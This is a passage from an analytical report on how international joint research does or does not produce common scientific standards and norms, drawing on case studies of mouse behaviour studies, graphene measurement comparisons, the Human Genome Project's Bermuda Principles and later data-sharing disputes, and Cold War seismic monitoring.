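*Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* later reported similar differences between laboratories outside North America. The study compared two mouse strains at sites that included Giessen, Munich, Münster, Zurich and Utrecht. One strain explored an unfamiliar object for longer than the other in Giessen but for less time in Zurich. For most measures, though, the laboratory affected how much the strains differed, not which strain scored higher.

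These results make it harder to interpret a count of how many laboratories have adopted a standard. Three laboratories can conscientiously follow the same project rule and still produce measurements that are far apart. An archive would show complete convergence in procedure, but the rule would not have achieved its purpose of allowing the data to be combined.

### The International Brain Laboratory

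The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups in Europe and the United States, had more success with a different kind of behaviour. *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* describes the task. A mouse, with its head held still, turns a small steering wheel to indicate whether an image has appeared to its left or right, and earns water for a correct answer. Some images are faint, so the mouse has to guess. The experimenters also change which side earns more water from one block of trials to the next.

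Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues (2021), at institutions including University College London, the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon and Princeton, reported on the task in *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*. According to *How to Control Behavioral Studies for Rodents*, a commentary on their preprint, mice that had completed training performed very similarly across seven laboratories, but their training had taken from 3 to 59 days. The commentary suggests that this variation was due partly to the animals' personalities and partly to how each laboratory routinely handled them. The collaboration had described how to accustom mice to the apparatus but had not standardised handling.

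The two studies measured different things, so this result does not refute Crabbe. Crabbe and colleagues mostly recorded how mice behaved in an unfamiliar place, while the International Brain Laboratory trained its mice, some for weeks, to do one thing for a reward. It also chose mice partly because they behave stably and reliably in decision-making studies. Some of the agreement may also result from selection. If a mouse counts as trained only when it performs well enough, the trained mice will resemble one another more than all the mice that began. The range of 3 to 59 days is therefore as informative about the laboratories as the similar performance at the end.

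*Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (Banga, Benson and colleagues, 2025) extended the question from behaviour to electrode recordings. These are harder to standardise because a small error in electrode placement can mean recording from different cells. By then the partners were producing data that others could use as a single collection. *Brain-wide organization of intrinsic timescales at single-neuron resolution*, for example, draws on 354 recording sessions with 115 mice in 12 laboratories.

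The same paper reports that the British Home Office licensed the experiments at University College London, while Princeton, Cold Spring Harbor and the University of California, Los Angeles, each relied on an institutional committee for ethical approval. So the partners shared a task and data but had no common procedure for deciding which experiments on mice to allow. These bodies may agree on nearly everything, but the joint work did not require them to, as the theory of boundary objects would predict.

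### How an interlaboratory comparison works

Materials scientists routinely investigate why laboratories disagree. The largest body of relevant experience comes from the Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards (VAMAS), which followed the 1982 G7 economic summit at Versailles. It aims to help trade in products made with advanced materials by giving standards a technical basis, according to *Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards* (2022), published by the American National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) take turns running the project in three-year cycles.

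VAMAS (2017) has guidelines for these comparisons that combine existing ISO guidance on validating methods, testing laboratories' proficiency and producing reference materials. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization. In outline, a comparison runs as follows:

1. The organiser picks a quantity that laboratories report inconsistently and writes a protocol for measuring it.
2. The organiser obtains a uniform material and sends a piece to each participant. If the pieces differ, the laboratories will seem to disagree even when all of them are right.
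3. Each laboratory follows the protocol, preferably several times, and returns its readings.
4. The organiser separates the variation within laboratories from the variation between them, and looks for causes.
5. The organiser revises the protocol and offers it to a standards committee.

The fourth step is where the arithmetic comes in. Suppose that three laboratories measure the same material twice each. Laboratory 1 gets 59 and 61, Laboratory 2 gets 69 and 71, and Laboratory 3 gets 79 and 81. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is convenient here because its parts add up:

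variance of all six readings = variance between the laboratories' averages + average variance within a laboratory

67.7 = 66.7 + 1.0

Each laboratory reproduces its own result closely, so its staff, working alone, would think their method precise. Almost all the variation lies between laboratories. Suppose the organiser then runs everyone's raw data through one computer program and gets averages of 68, 70 and 72. The variance between laboratories falls from 66.7 to 2.7, so differences in data analysis caused 96 per cent of it. The rest must come from the instruments or the people using them.

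Laboratories can also agree on a wrong answer, as when three laboratories all report 70 but the true value is 75. For this reason, organisers like to include a certified reference material, whose value specialists have already established. The same risk is one reason why VAMAS works with the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French name). BIPM's *VAMAS* mentions the traceability of measurements and the estimation of uncertainty among the problems on which they cooperate.

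VAMAS places few obligations on participating laboratories. It continues under memoranda of understanding between Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain, the United States and the European Commission, but laboratories from other countries may join a study. Freiman and Early (2001), in *VAMAS*, say that qualified participants need only take an active part in the work. A laboratory does not have to promise to use the resulting method.

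Surface analysis is an early example of how results reach ISO. VAMAS participants compared measurements from two kinds of electron spectroscopy, which identify the elements on a material's surface, and proposed procedures for making them more accurate. An ISO committee, TC 201, then discussed the proposals. Some became ISO standards (Yoshihara 1999, *International Standardization of Surface Analysis*), but the scientists' agreement did not bind the committee.

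Freiman and Early count more than 60 draft or adopted standards that VAMAS had helped to produce by 2001, when it had 19 working areas on subjects from ceramics to superconductors. This is good evidence that joint research can reach the fifth level of convergence, formal standards. However, the count combines drafts with adopted texts and national standards with international ones, and it is unclear how many of the standards would have appeared without VAMAS. VAMAS, like the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, also set out to prepare common rules.

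### Seventeen laboratories and graphene

*International interlaboratory comparison of Raman spectroscopic analysis of CVD-grown graphene* (Turner, Paton and colleagues, 2022) shows the process in more detail. Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Manufacturers can grow it over large areas from a hot gas, a method called chemical vapour deposition (CVD). To check its quality, laboratories often use Raman spectroscopy, in which they shine a laser on the sheet and record how the scattered light changes colour. The relative heights of two peaks in the resulting graph, known as G and 2D, and the width of the 2D peak help to show whether the sheet is a single layer.

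NPL led the study with money from the European Union's Graphene Flagship. The study's protocol came from a good practice guide that NPL had written with the University of Manchester. Graphenea, a Spanish company, supplied the samples. Seventeen participants from thirteen countries made the measurements. They included universities, two companies, and the national measurement institutes of the United States, China, India and Brazil.

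All the laboratories used the same protocol on the same kind of graphene. Many of their results agreed fairly well, but the ratio between the 2D and G peaks differed by up to 200 per cent. In the version of the abstract posted by Hight Walker of NIST, this difference is relative to the lead participant's value, so if the lead laboratory found a ratio of 2, another might have reported 6.

Turner and colleagues traced this to a missing calibration. A spectrometer detects some colours better than others, and the two peaks have different colours. If an instrument detects light from the G peak half as efficiently as light from the 2D peak, it will double the ratio, however carefully its operator follows the other instructions. According to NPL, calibrating with a certified reference material can drastically reduce the variation.

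Another disagreement came from the software. To find the width of a peak, a program fits a smooth curve to the data and measures the curve. One common choice is a Lorentzian, a bell-like curve with long tails. Another is a pseudo-Voigt curve, which is a weighted average of a Lorentzian and a Gaussian, the familiar normal curve:

pseudo-Voigt = *w* × Lorentzian + (1 − *w*) × Gaussian

Because the program can adjust *w* between 0 and 1, the curve can match the peak's shape more closely. The widths reported by different software packages had a standard deviation 15 times as large when the packages fitted Lorentzians as when they fitted pseudo-Voigt curves. In its announcement, NPL also described reducing differences in peak width by "orders of magnitude", which seems overstated because a factor of 15 is only slightly more than one order of magnitude.

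The graphene results are more encouraging than Crabbe's. In both cases large differences between laboratories remained under a common protocol, but the graphene researchers found specific causes that a better protocol can address. Such causes are probably easier to find with graphene than with mice, because researchers can reanalyse the same spectrum with different curves as often as they like, whereas a mouse is no longer naive after its first test in the plus maze and so can't repeat it under the same conditions in another laboratory.

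### From the comparison to a standard

The study was meant to support ISO/TS 21356-2, an ISO technical specification on the structure of CVD graphene. The specification was still a draft when the results appeared in 2022. In January 2026 it was in press and due out that year, according to the University of Manchester's *Manchester leads global study to set graphene quality standard* (2026). NPL (2026) wrote in the same month that the new standard "has been developed", which does not necessarily mean it had been published. The German standards body DIN lists a European adoption of it as a planned document on its page *Nanotechnologies*. Meanwhile, Manchester, NPL and 15 other institutes had completed a second comparison for the specification, which used electron microscopes to tell one layer from several.

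British institutions were prominent throughout. NPL led the 2022 comparison and its guide supplied the protocol. The electron microscopy study also built on the guide. Krasner would presumably ask who gains when everyone adopts one country's procedure. Power is not obviously the explanation, because NPL also did much of the work and published evidence of where its own protocol fell short. But whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, which governments and companies have recognised.

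The Chinese press has been frank about this. *China's graphene takes the lead in standards* (Hua Ling, 2026), an article in *Science and Technology Daily*, reports on two graphene specifications that Chinese university teams led at the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), another standards body. An industry representative tells Hua that China had long been stuck with "Chinese capacity, foreign rules" and has now moved from exporting products to exporting standards. One specification gives an optical method for determining how much of a CVD graphene film has one layer or two. DIN's summary of the ISO document also covers the number of layers and lists optical microscopy among the methods, so the two texts at least overlap, and they may complement each other.

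China's National Institute of Metrology was one of the seventeen participants in the 2022 comparison, but this evidently did not end the contest over who writes the rules. We should not have expected it to, because partners can agree on how wide a peak is while each still prefers a standard that its own industry drafted. The two laboratories choosing between format A and format B are in roughly that position.

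### Whether laboratories keep the protocol

The graphene study shows how far apart the laboratories' results were and how much closer better methods could bring them, but it does not show that the laboratories have since changed their methods. The factor of 15 comes from comparing two ways of fitting a curve. A program can switch between them in seconds, but a research group that has spent a decade comparing its peak widths with its own earlier Lorentzian results has a reason not to switch.

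There are some signs that participants learned from the comparison. Amaia Zurutuza, Graphenea's scientific director, told NPL it was "incredible that such disparate values were obtained on the same samples", and said the company would take part in another comparison. In Checkel's terms this is simple learning, because Zurutuza already wanted accurate measurements and found out that they were harder to get than she had thought. The organisers did not ask whether participants had changed their view of what researchers owe one another, and nothing suggests that she or anyone else had.

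Commercial pressure may do more than the comparison to keep the protocol in use. Hua's sources complain that Chinese exporters have had to repeat tests and certification because Chinese and foreign testing standards did not match. Such a company will adopt a common method if its customers accept the results, whether or not its scientists took part in joint research. This would be spillover to the fourth level through coordination, with no change in values. The spillover would also be hard to credit to the comparison alone, since the customers' demand for a common method came from outside it.

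The mouse studies and the graphene comparison measured agreement while participants knew that someone would examine their results, so they don't show whether the laboratories follow the same practices at other times. An organiser could learn more by asking the same laboratories, two years later, for the calibration records and fitting settings from their ordinary work. If fifteen of the seventeen graphene laboratories had begun to calibrate routinely, and few similar laboratories outside the study had, that would be fairly strong evidence of convergence at the third level. Government AI institutes later adopted the same basic design when they began running common tests on the same models, and their evidence is likely to have the same gap.

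## Data sharing in the Human Genome Project and after

Between 1990 and 2003 the Human Genome Project produced the first reference DNA sequences for humans and five other species. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and China worked on the human sequence, and the project's leaders expected them to put new data online within about a day. Many scientists still cite this as an example of an international project changing how a whole field behaves. In *The Bermuda Triangle*, Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018) checked this account against meeting transcripts, handwritten notes, letters between funders and interviews with participants.

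### What the Bermuda Principles changed

In the early 1990s most molecular biologists released a DNA sequence only when they published an article about it. In 1992 two American funders of the genome project, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, told their grantees to deposit maps and sequences in public databases within six months of producing them. The six months gave researchers time to check the data, gain some advantage from their work and, where necessary, apply for patents.

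The Bermuda Principles were much stricter. In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, invited about 50 scientists and officials to a hotel in Bermuda to plan the human sequencing. John Sulston, director of the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, which the Trust funded, and Robert Waterston, of Washington University in St. Louis, proposed immediate release. The resulting text asked large sequencing centres to do four things:

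- put all their human sequence in the public domain
- release unfinished stretches of sequence as soon as possible, which "in some centres" meant automatically every day for stretches longer than 1,000 DNA letters
- send finished sequence to the public databases immediately
- announce which regions of the genome they planned to work on, so that others could choose different ones.

The first request was a norm of conduct, while the length threshold was a technical standard that delegates could adjust as their machines improved. In 1997 they raised it to 2,000 letters. They also agreed that finished sequence should contain no more than one error in 10,000 letters.

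### A habit of worm researchers

Daily release began among biologists who studied *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Sydney Brenner started this research in Cambridge in the 1960s, and many of his visitors later set up their own worm laboratories. By the late 1980s there were about 100 such laboratories in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their projects took years, so the researchers shared early results at meetings and in a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, partly to avoid duplicating work.

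Sharing became more useful when Sulston set out to map the worm's genome in 1983. His laboratory copied random fragments of worm DNA in bacteria, looked for fragments that overlapped, and joined them into longer stretches. If one fragment carries markers A, B and C and another carries C, D and E, the order is probably A to E. But a mistaken match at C would put D and E in the wrong place. A laboratory studying the gene at D may notice the error if it sees the map in time. It can also ask for the fragment containing its gene instead of searching for it. Early sharing improved the map and helped distant laboratories coordinate their work.

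How early Sulston and Waterston shared their data depended on the technology. In the 1980s Sulston sent out his progress on magnetic tape and often had to wait a month or more to do so. Until 1993 the two released only finished sequence, because unfinished sequence contained too many errors for others to build on. Better software for assembling sequence and estimating its accuracy made them more confident, and from about the end of 1994 they aimed to release everything daily, but in January 1996, a month before the Bermuda meeting, the Sanger Centre reported that it was updating its public files weekly.

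The worm laboratories are better evidence that joint research can produce norms than the Bermuda meetings are. They worked on one organism in several countries, found that early release helped them, and came to expect it of one another. In 1996 one worm researcher described the worm map to the other delegates as "a communal property". Still, the norm caused tension between researchers who needed publications to finish a doctorate or win a permanent post and colleagues in Cambridge who could wait. It was also easier to follow because the worm had little commercial value, so nobody gave up a valuable patent by sharing. Yeast researchers also mapped and sequenced a genome across borders, but they did not develop the same norm. Maynard Olson, one of their leaders, usually showed his maps to collaborators before publication but never released data daily, mostly because he worried about quality.

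### The argument in Bermuda

Many delegates shared Olson's worry. One said that colleagues were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis", since everyone would see what had gone wrong in the past two weeks. The delegates had slower precedents to choose from. Projects mapping the mouse and human genomes had just cut their delay from 90 days to 30, and a plant genome project had settled on three months. Sulston and Waterston kept defending daily release. Later that year, Sulston and his Sanger Centre colleague David Bentley said that unfinished data was only a preliminary release, which people could ignore. They added that releasing it would avoid any suspicion that large centres were exploiting the sequence unfairly.

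Olson boycotted the meeting and afterwards wrote to Waterston to complain about the "conversion of a technical issue into a moral one". In this report's terms, he thought his colleagues had turned a technical standard into a norm of conduct, which made a scientist who wanted another week to check a machine look selfish.

Patents gave the delegates another reason to agree. Several companies were trying to patent short fragments of genes whose function nobody knew, and the NIH had done the same before dropping its applications. Most delegates accepted patents on genes with an established use but disliked them on raw sequence. Daily release would make the sequence *prior art*, existing knowledge that a later applicant cannot claim to have invented, so it also appealed to people who did not particularly care about the customs of worm biology.

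The meeting ended with a show of hands. Official accounts described the vote as unanimous, but Francis Collins, who ran the NIH's genome centre, wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one part of his notes and "I think we agreed" in another. Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust remembered dissenting voices. Olson, who was not in the room, later doubted that there had been even a majority. The delegates voted as individuals, and most had no authority to commit the agencies that paid them.

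### How six countries came to comply

The NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing. Maxson Jones and colleagues judge that the two funders could have sequenced the whole genome without partners, and so could credibly threaten to leave a country out.

In Britain, the Wellcome Trust made the Principles a condition of its human sequencing grants in 1996. It had little need to enforce them, because the staff of the Sanger Centre had helped invent the practice.

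American compliance took more work. In April 1996 Collins added rapid release to the conditions of the NIH's sequencing grants. He could not forbid patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets grantees patent what they invent with public money, so the NIH warned that raw sequence was unsuitable for patents and said it would watch for attempts to patent it. The Department of Energy never adopted a formal policy, and Aristides Patrinos, who led its biological research, was sceptical of nightly release, but the department was complying by 1998. Patrinos recalled that the NIH could easily have ignored any protest.

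The daily release rule put laboratories outside the United States at a greater disadvantage. An American laboratory could publish a sequence and still apply for a patent within a year, but many other countries had no such grace period. Daily release could therefore prevent a German laboratory from patenting a gene, even if the laboratory later discovered what the gene did. As in the telecommunications disputes Krasner studied, the most powerful partners preferred an arrangement that happened to harm them less.

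Germany's policy was the most obviously incompatible. The federal research ministry invited eight companies, including Bayer and BASF, to help turn its genome programme into products. Laboratories could keep new data confidential for up to six months, and the companies then had three months of privileged access, so the public might wait nine months. In exchange, the companies funded a patenting and licensing agency, but no sequencing. Delegates at the 1997 Bermuda meeting objected strongly. That March, Collins and Patrinos wrote to the ministry that if Germany kept the restrictions, it would by definition not be taking part in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing consortium, also threatened to refuse a grant worth about $12 million unless he could publish immediately.

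The ministry informally suspended the companies' access in March 1997 and had ended it for the sequencing consortium by the 1998 meeting. It later said it had mainly wanted to spare its scientists distress and keep them equal members of the research community. But the consortium held only three of the programme's 60 grants, and the old rule still applied to the other laboratories until 2004. The ministry has since been unable to trace any patent directly to the delay.

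In Japan the difficulty was mostly with finished sequence. By 1998 laboratories had up to three months to report it to the government's science and technology agency, which then took about three months to check it before release. Some delegates suspected that the agency was looking for patents. In March 1998 Collins, Patrinos and Morgan complained to Ken-ichi Matsubara, a senior Japanese geneticist, that only Yoshiyuki Sakaki of the University of Tokyo seemed to be releasing unfinished data promptly, and they warned of consequences for international cooperation. Masahira Hattori, who worked with Sakaki, remembers that Keio University also released unfinished data promptly. Later that year Sakaki took charge of a new sequencing programme that followed the Principles, while two other teams finished their grants under the old rules. Japan adopted no new policy, and Sakaki described the arrangement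 as a "non-written agreement".

France avoided a public dispute. Jean Weissenbach, who directed the national sequencing centre, Genoscope, recalled that the French basic research agency accepted the Principles at once. But the research ministry wanted patents in return for its money, and in 1997 the government was still considering privileged access for French companies. Weissenbach feared the kind of criticism Germany had received. Genoscope released sequence from its own projects daily but could not promise the same for work with other French laboratories. Weissenbach said Genoscope was "not as strong as the Sanger Centre", which could impose its rules on collaborators.

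China joined in 1999 on condition that its funders accept daily data release, so there was no earlier disagreement inside the project for joint work to resolve.

### Persuasion, pressure and prior agreement

Prior agreement explains where the rule came from and who first supported it. Sulston and Waterston already had a working system when they arrived in Bermuda, and Rosenthal had been a postdoctoral researcher in Sulston's laboratory. Weissenbach and apparently Sakaki also favoured early release before their governments had fully accepted it. American and British pressure thus strengthened scientists who were already trying to change policy at home. Rosenthal asked the foreign funders to help press his own ministry.

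Collins is the clearest example of someone being persuaded. Before he joined the NIH, he had raced other geneticists to find disease genes, and Sulston surprised him by insisting that any data from a joint project go to everybody. Collins recalled in 2012 that he had accepted the argument by about 1992, at least for sequence of unknown function. He then used his position to put the rule into grants. But Sulston had made openness a requirement of working together, so Collins also had a practical reason to accept the argument.

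The other countries accepted the Principles mainly because of conditional funding and the threat of exclusion. The German ministry exempted from its policy only the few laboratories whose membership was at risk. If Sulston's arguments had convinced it, we would expect it to have changed the policy for all its laboratories. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that the Principles entered agency policy only in the genome divisions of the NIH and at the Wellcome Trust. Germany, Japan and France therefore converged at the first level, the project rule, but changed little at the second. Genoscope went slightly further, since it planned to apply the same rule to its work on the puffer fish, which was not one of the project's species.

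Even within the project, centres did not always follow the daily release rule. In 1997 some were releasing data only quarterly because of technical problems, and some directors never tried to meet the daily standard. Daily release became more practical in 1999, when the project concentrated its sequencing in the five largest and most advanced centres. Some of that improvement must have come from the slower centres dropping out.

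Competition from outside also made the rule more important. In 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the genome sooner and sell access to a database. He promised quarterly public releases, which the company never delivered. When members of Congress asked why the government should keep paying for the public project, Collins pointed to its daily release of data. Waterston doubts that the Principles would have had so much influence without Celera. If he is right, some of the influence that people now attribute to cooperation came from having a common opponent.

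### The rule in later projects

The success of the public sequence gave funders a reason to extend the rule. Maxson Jones and colleagues report that the economist Heidi Williams compared genes first sequenced by the public project with genes covered by Celera's database restrictions. The public genes had 20 to 30 per cent more scientific citations and a similar advantage in the development of diagnostic tests.

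In 2003 the Wellcome Trust held a meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, to decide how widely the Principles should apply. Powledge's *Revisiting Bermuda* describes a proposal to cover all sequence data, and perhaps eventually research on protein structures. At the time, American genome funders gave their large centres 24 hours to release assembled sequence and a week to release raw fragments. The meeting extended the Principles to "community resource projects", which researchers set up mainly to produce data for others to use. It asked these projects to release data rapidly, before publication, but did not require daily release.

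Under the Bermuda Principles, a laboratory that released its data at once risked having somebody else publish the analysis first. The Fort Lauderdale meeting also addressed this problem, asking data producers to release early, users to credit them properly, and funders to pay for the databases. It had no formal way to enforce these requests and relied on good manners and peer pressure.

The International HapMap Project, an early community resource project, catalogued common differences between people's genomes. Another large project, ENCODE, set out to discover what the parts of the genome do and accepted that its members might patent some findings. The Bermuda delegates had never opposed patents on genes whose function a laboratory had worked out, so this was a smaller departure from Bermuda than it seems. Meetings in Amsterdam in 2008 and Toronto in 2009 then extended rapid release to more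 kinds of genomic data and to data on proteins.

This is spillover, since the rule reached projects and fields that had no part in the original agreement. But the same funders often carried the rule from one project to the next, so conditional funding remains a plausible explanation. The recommendations that leading scientists and funders made at the meetings are also weaker evidence than the dates when ordinary laboratories released their data. Agreement about data did not lead to agreement about other conduct in genetics, as the genome-editing scandal of 2018 showed.

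### Patients' data and the Global Alliance

The Bermuda rule was easiest to apply to an anonymous reference sequence. When researchers began to collect thousands of genomes along with medical records, unrestricted release could expose patients' private information. *Sharing Data to Build a Medical Information Commons* (Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones, 2017) describes how open release had to adapt to such data, to differing national laws on privacy and research ethics, and to a growing commercial sector.

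The usual answer is controlled access, in which a researcher applies to a committee, explains the planned study, and signs an agreement before seeing the data. The committee may refuse, and it may treat foreign applicants differently. The UK government's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (July 2026) sets out how the government expects holders of data it has funded to decide on applications, and raises particular issues for applications from abroad. Controlled access may be entirely justified, but it brings national rules back into a field that had tried to keep them out.

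The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health tries to make these separate systems work together. Jaclyn Estrin, its senior science writer, describes its mission as a shared global approach to "responsible, broad, and democratised use" of genomic and health data. Much of its practical work is on standard ways to store, describe and request data. For example, it maintains a set of codes for the conditions attached to a dataset, such as a restriction to research on one disease. A hospital in Sweden and one in Japan can use the same code for this restriction while following their own national laws and keeping their own committees. The codes therefore resemble Star and Griesemer's standardised forms, and do not require the hospitals to agree on how much patients should share.

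### Signs that sharing has weakened

Powell (2021), in *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, reports that scientists are struggling to keep genomic information free. Researchers have produced genetic data on tens of millions of people, but she questions whether others can access it as easily as the early policies implied. A more recent comment in *Nature Reviews Genetics* is titled *Genomic data sharing: you don't know what you've got (till it's gone)*.

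Such alarm is worth taking seriously, but to measure a decline we would need to know what share of datasets outsiders could obtain each year and how long they had to wait. We would also need to separate researchers who hold back data for their own advantage from those protecting patients, because only the first group is abandoning the norm. Powell may also be comparing the present with an idealised past. She writes that the Bermuda agreement allowed "no delays, no exceptions", whereas Maxson Jones and Cook-Deegan (2021), in *Complicated legacies*, say the project's leaders agreed "with some caveats". One fairly large caveat was Germany's exemption for three grants out of 60.

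### GISAID and the open databases

Researchers who sequence viruses disagree about the rules for sharing data. GenBank in the United States and its partner databases in Europe and Japan follow the Bermuda approach. They copy one another's sequences and let anyone download them without registering. GISAID, which began in 2008 with influenza and later became a main source of coronavirus genomes, requires users to identify themselves. Users must also agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and not pass the sequences on to people outside the system.

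GISAID grew out of a dispute over bird flu, when Indonesia and other countries objected that foreigners were benefiting from samples those countries had supplied. Its terms make the courtesies agreed at Fort Lauderdale contractually binding. GISAID can also cut off users who break the terms, which is the kind of penalty missing from the basic data-sharing game.

de Lima Campos and Sylvester, in *Open access or open extraction?*, a sponsored opinion article by a Brazilian and a Namibian researcher, make the case for registration in general. They describe how a Brazilian public laboratory sequenced a coronavirus sample and uploaded the result within hours, after which nobody could tell who had used it or whether any benefit would return. They want a system of registered users under the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement. Richer countries have replied that registration could slow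 research and interrupt automatic exchange between computers. The two researchers answer that controlled-access databases already serve tens of thousands of people. That is a good reply to the claim that registration is incompatible with research, but software that compares millions of viral genomes every day may need more freedom than a person who logs in to study one dataset.

As another way to share the benefits, KEI's *IGWG 5* (2026), a statement by the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, suggests that governments should take responsibility for enforcing the obligations that come with sequence data if negotiators want it to be shared without contracts. Experience with a separate international fund, which asks companies to pay voluntarily for their use of genetic data from plants, animals and microbes, supports the demand for enforcement. According to Asianet Newsable's *Global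 Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments*, governments expected the fund to raise about $1 billion a year, but by 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588. Even if the money came in, it would be hard to tell whom to pay, because only 16 per cent of the sequences in the open databases record a country of origin.

Supporters of GISAID and supporters of the open databases both want laboratories to release sequences quickly, but they disagree about what users owe in return. Decades of international work on sequencing have not settled the question. A researcher could follow GISAID's rules carefully and still seem to a supporter of the open databases to be withholding data from the public.

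### Claims at the thirtieth anniversary

In February 2026 geneticists and officials returned to the same hotel in Bermuda for an anniversary conference. Before the event, the Royal Gazette's *Bermuda Principles organises conference on genomics* said that more than 200 scientists would attend. Afterwards, its *Genomic conference hailed a success for Bermuda* reported the organisers' figure of 92 visitors to the island, from 19 countries. Bernews' *30 Years Of Bermuda Principles Celebrated* (2026) quoted a spokesperson calling the event a "resounding success" for global collaboration.

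The Bermuda Principles were new in how quickly they asked laboratories to release unfinished data, but they were not the first data sharing agreement. GenBank and its European and Japanese partners had arranged in the 1980s to exchange sequences daily, and the two American agencies had required release before publication since 1992. The Bermuda Principles Foundation, a non-profit organisation, was therefore wrong to call the Principles "the first ever data sharing agreement in the world" when it announced the conference (Bernews, *Bermuda Principles 30th Anniversary Conference*, 2025).

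BGI Group (2026), a Chinese genomics company that took part in the original project, says that it has followed the Principles ever since and that they have become a general norm of open science in genomics. This account is promotional, and the dates on which BGI's later projects released their data would be better evidence. At the conference, Liu Weibin, a BGI vice-president, presented a plan for a second Human Genome Project that would sequence at least 1 per cent of the world's population, or roughly 80 million people.

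The company also reports that the meeting produced a first draft of a "Bermuda Principles 2.0 Action Framework". According to the company's summary, the draft treats genomic data as a global public good, is meant to combine open sharing with security, and calls for more support for poorer regions and more coordination between national genome projects. The summary gives no deadline for releasing data. A 24-hour rule would be difficult to apply to the genomes of 80 million identifiable people, most of which would presumably need controlled access.

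## Joint research between governments that distrusted each other

Between 1976 and 1996 the Group of Scientific Experts, a body of government-appointed specialists at the disarmament conference in Geneva, designed and tried out a worldwide network for detecting underground nuclear explosions. It did this even though nobody in Cold War talks on nuclear testing could threaten to leave a country out, as the main funders of the Human Genome Project could. A monitoring network without the Soviet Union or the United States would have been of little use. The group's work is probably the best example of rivals producing a technical standard through joint research.

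### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Sound waves and radioactive debris reveal nuclear tests in the air or the sea. If a test is deep enough underground to contain its debris, distant observers can detect only its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The United States carried out the first such test, Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957. Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that the Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no instrument more than 400 km away had detected it. After scientists protested, the Commission raised the figure to 3,700 km, citing a record from Alaska that contained many similar signals from the same day.

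Seismologists look for several differences between explosions and earthquakes:

- Nuclear tests take place close to the surface, while many earthquakes start far below it. Part of the energy travels up, bounces off the surface and reaches the station after the direct wave. The depth is roughly the wave's speed times the delay, divided by two. With a speed of 6 km per second and a delay of 10 seconds, the source was about 30 km down, too deep for a bomb.
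- An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull.
- An earthquake usually sends stronger slow waves along the Earth's surface than an explosion whose first waves are equally strong.

These differences are hard to see in small events because the ground is never completely still. One remedy is an array, a group of seismometers whose records a computer adds together. With 25 instruments, the signal grows 25-fold, but unrelated noise grows only about fivefold.

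Eastern and Western experts met in Geneva in July 1958 to discuss a monitoring network. Console reports a British proposal for 160 to 170 posts, which would have identified 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest, which Soviet experts put at about 20 a year and American experts at about 100. Each estimate suited its own side, since the Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors and the United States wanted to send them. The two countries and Britain left underground testing legal when they banned most other nuclear tests in 1963.

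The United States meanwhile did much of its research with allies. It paid for a large array in Norway. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, explains that the geology there favours recording Soviet tests. In its review of the book, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) recalls a time of "maximum secrecy and minimal trust". According to the review, a comparison with both superpowers' records after the Cold War showed that the array had registered all their tests.

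### A permanent group in Geneva

Experts continued to meet occasionally at the Geneva conference until 1973. Two Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, then concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. Sweden proposed a standing group with a mandate from governments, and the conference created it on 22 July 1976. According to Console's list, 27 countries took part in the early sessions. India attended the first session, and Pakistan came to at least one of the next three.

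The group divided the work so that governments did not have to trust one another's judgement. Each country would choose its own stations and send their measurements to international data centres, which would calculate where and when each event happened and send the results to everyone. Every country would have access to all the data and "would draw its own conclusions" about whether a test had occurred (Romney, Campanella and colleagues, 1986, *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*). A Soviet and an American analyst could therefore use the same arrival time while disagreeing about what caused the signal, much as groups use one of Star and Griesemer's standardised forms.

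The group distinguished two kinds of data. *Level I* data were short numerical summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, which stations would report routinely. *Level II* data were mainly waveforms, the full records of how the ground moved, which countries would supply on request for events of particular interest. Waveforms took up far more space but let other countries check the analyst's reading.

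### Three worldwide tests

Small trials in 1980 and 1981 used the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications system, which already linked national weather services. The trials revealed enough problems that the group planned a much larger exercise, the first of three.

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 (main phase) | January 1995 to February 2000 |
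| Participation | 37 countries, 75 stations | 34 countries, 60 stations | More than 50 countries |
| Data | Level I | Levels I and II | Seismic data in real time, with other kinds added later |
| International centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | The same three and Canberra | One prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia |

The official account of the first test is the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986). Only 74 per cent of the Level I messages reached the data centres at the first attempt. Requests to resend missing messages raised this to 83 per cent. Arrival rates varied widely by place, with 96 per cent arriving from Europe but only 40 per cent from Peru. Organisational problems, such as wrong headings and late notice of who was taking part, probably caused more losses than the equipment did.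 The two weeks of preparation were far too short, and the group recommended at least six.

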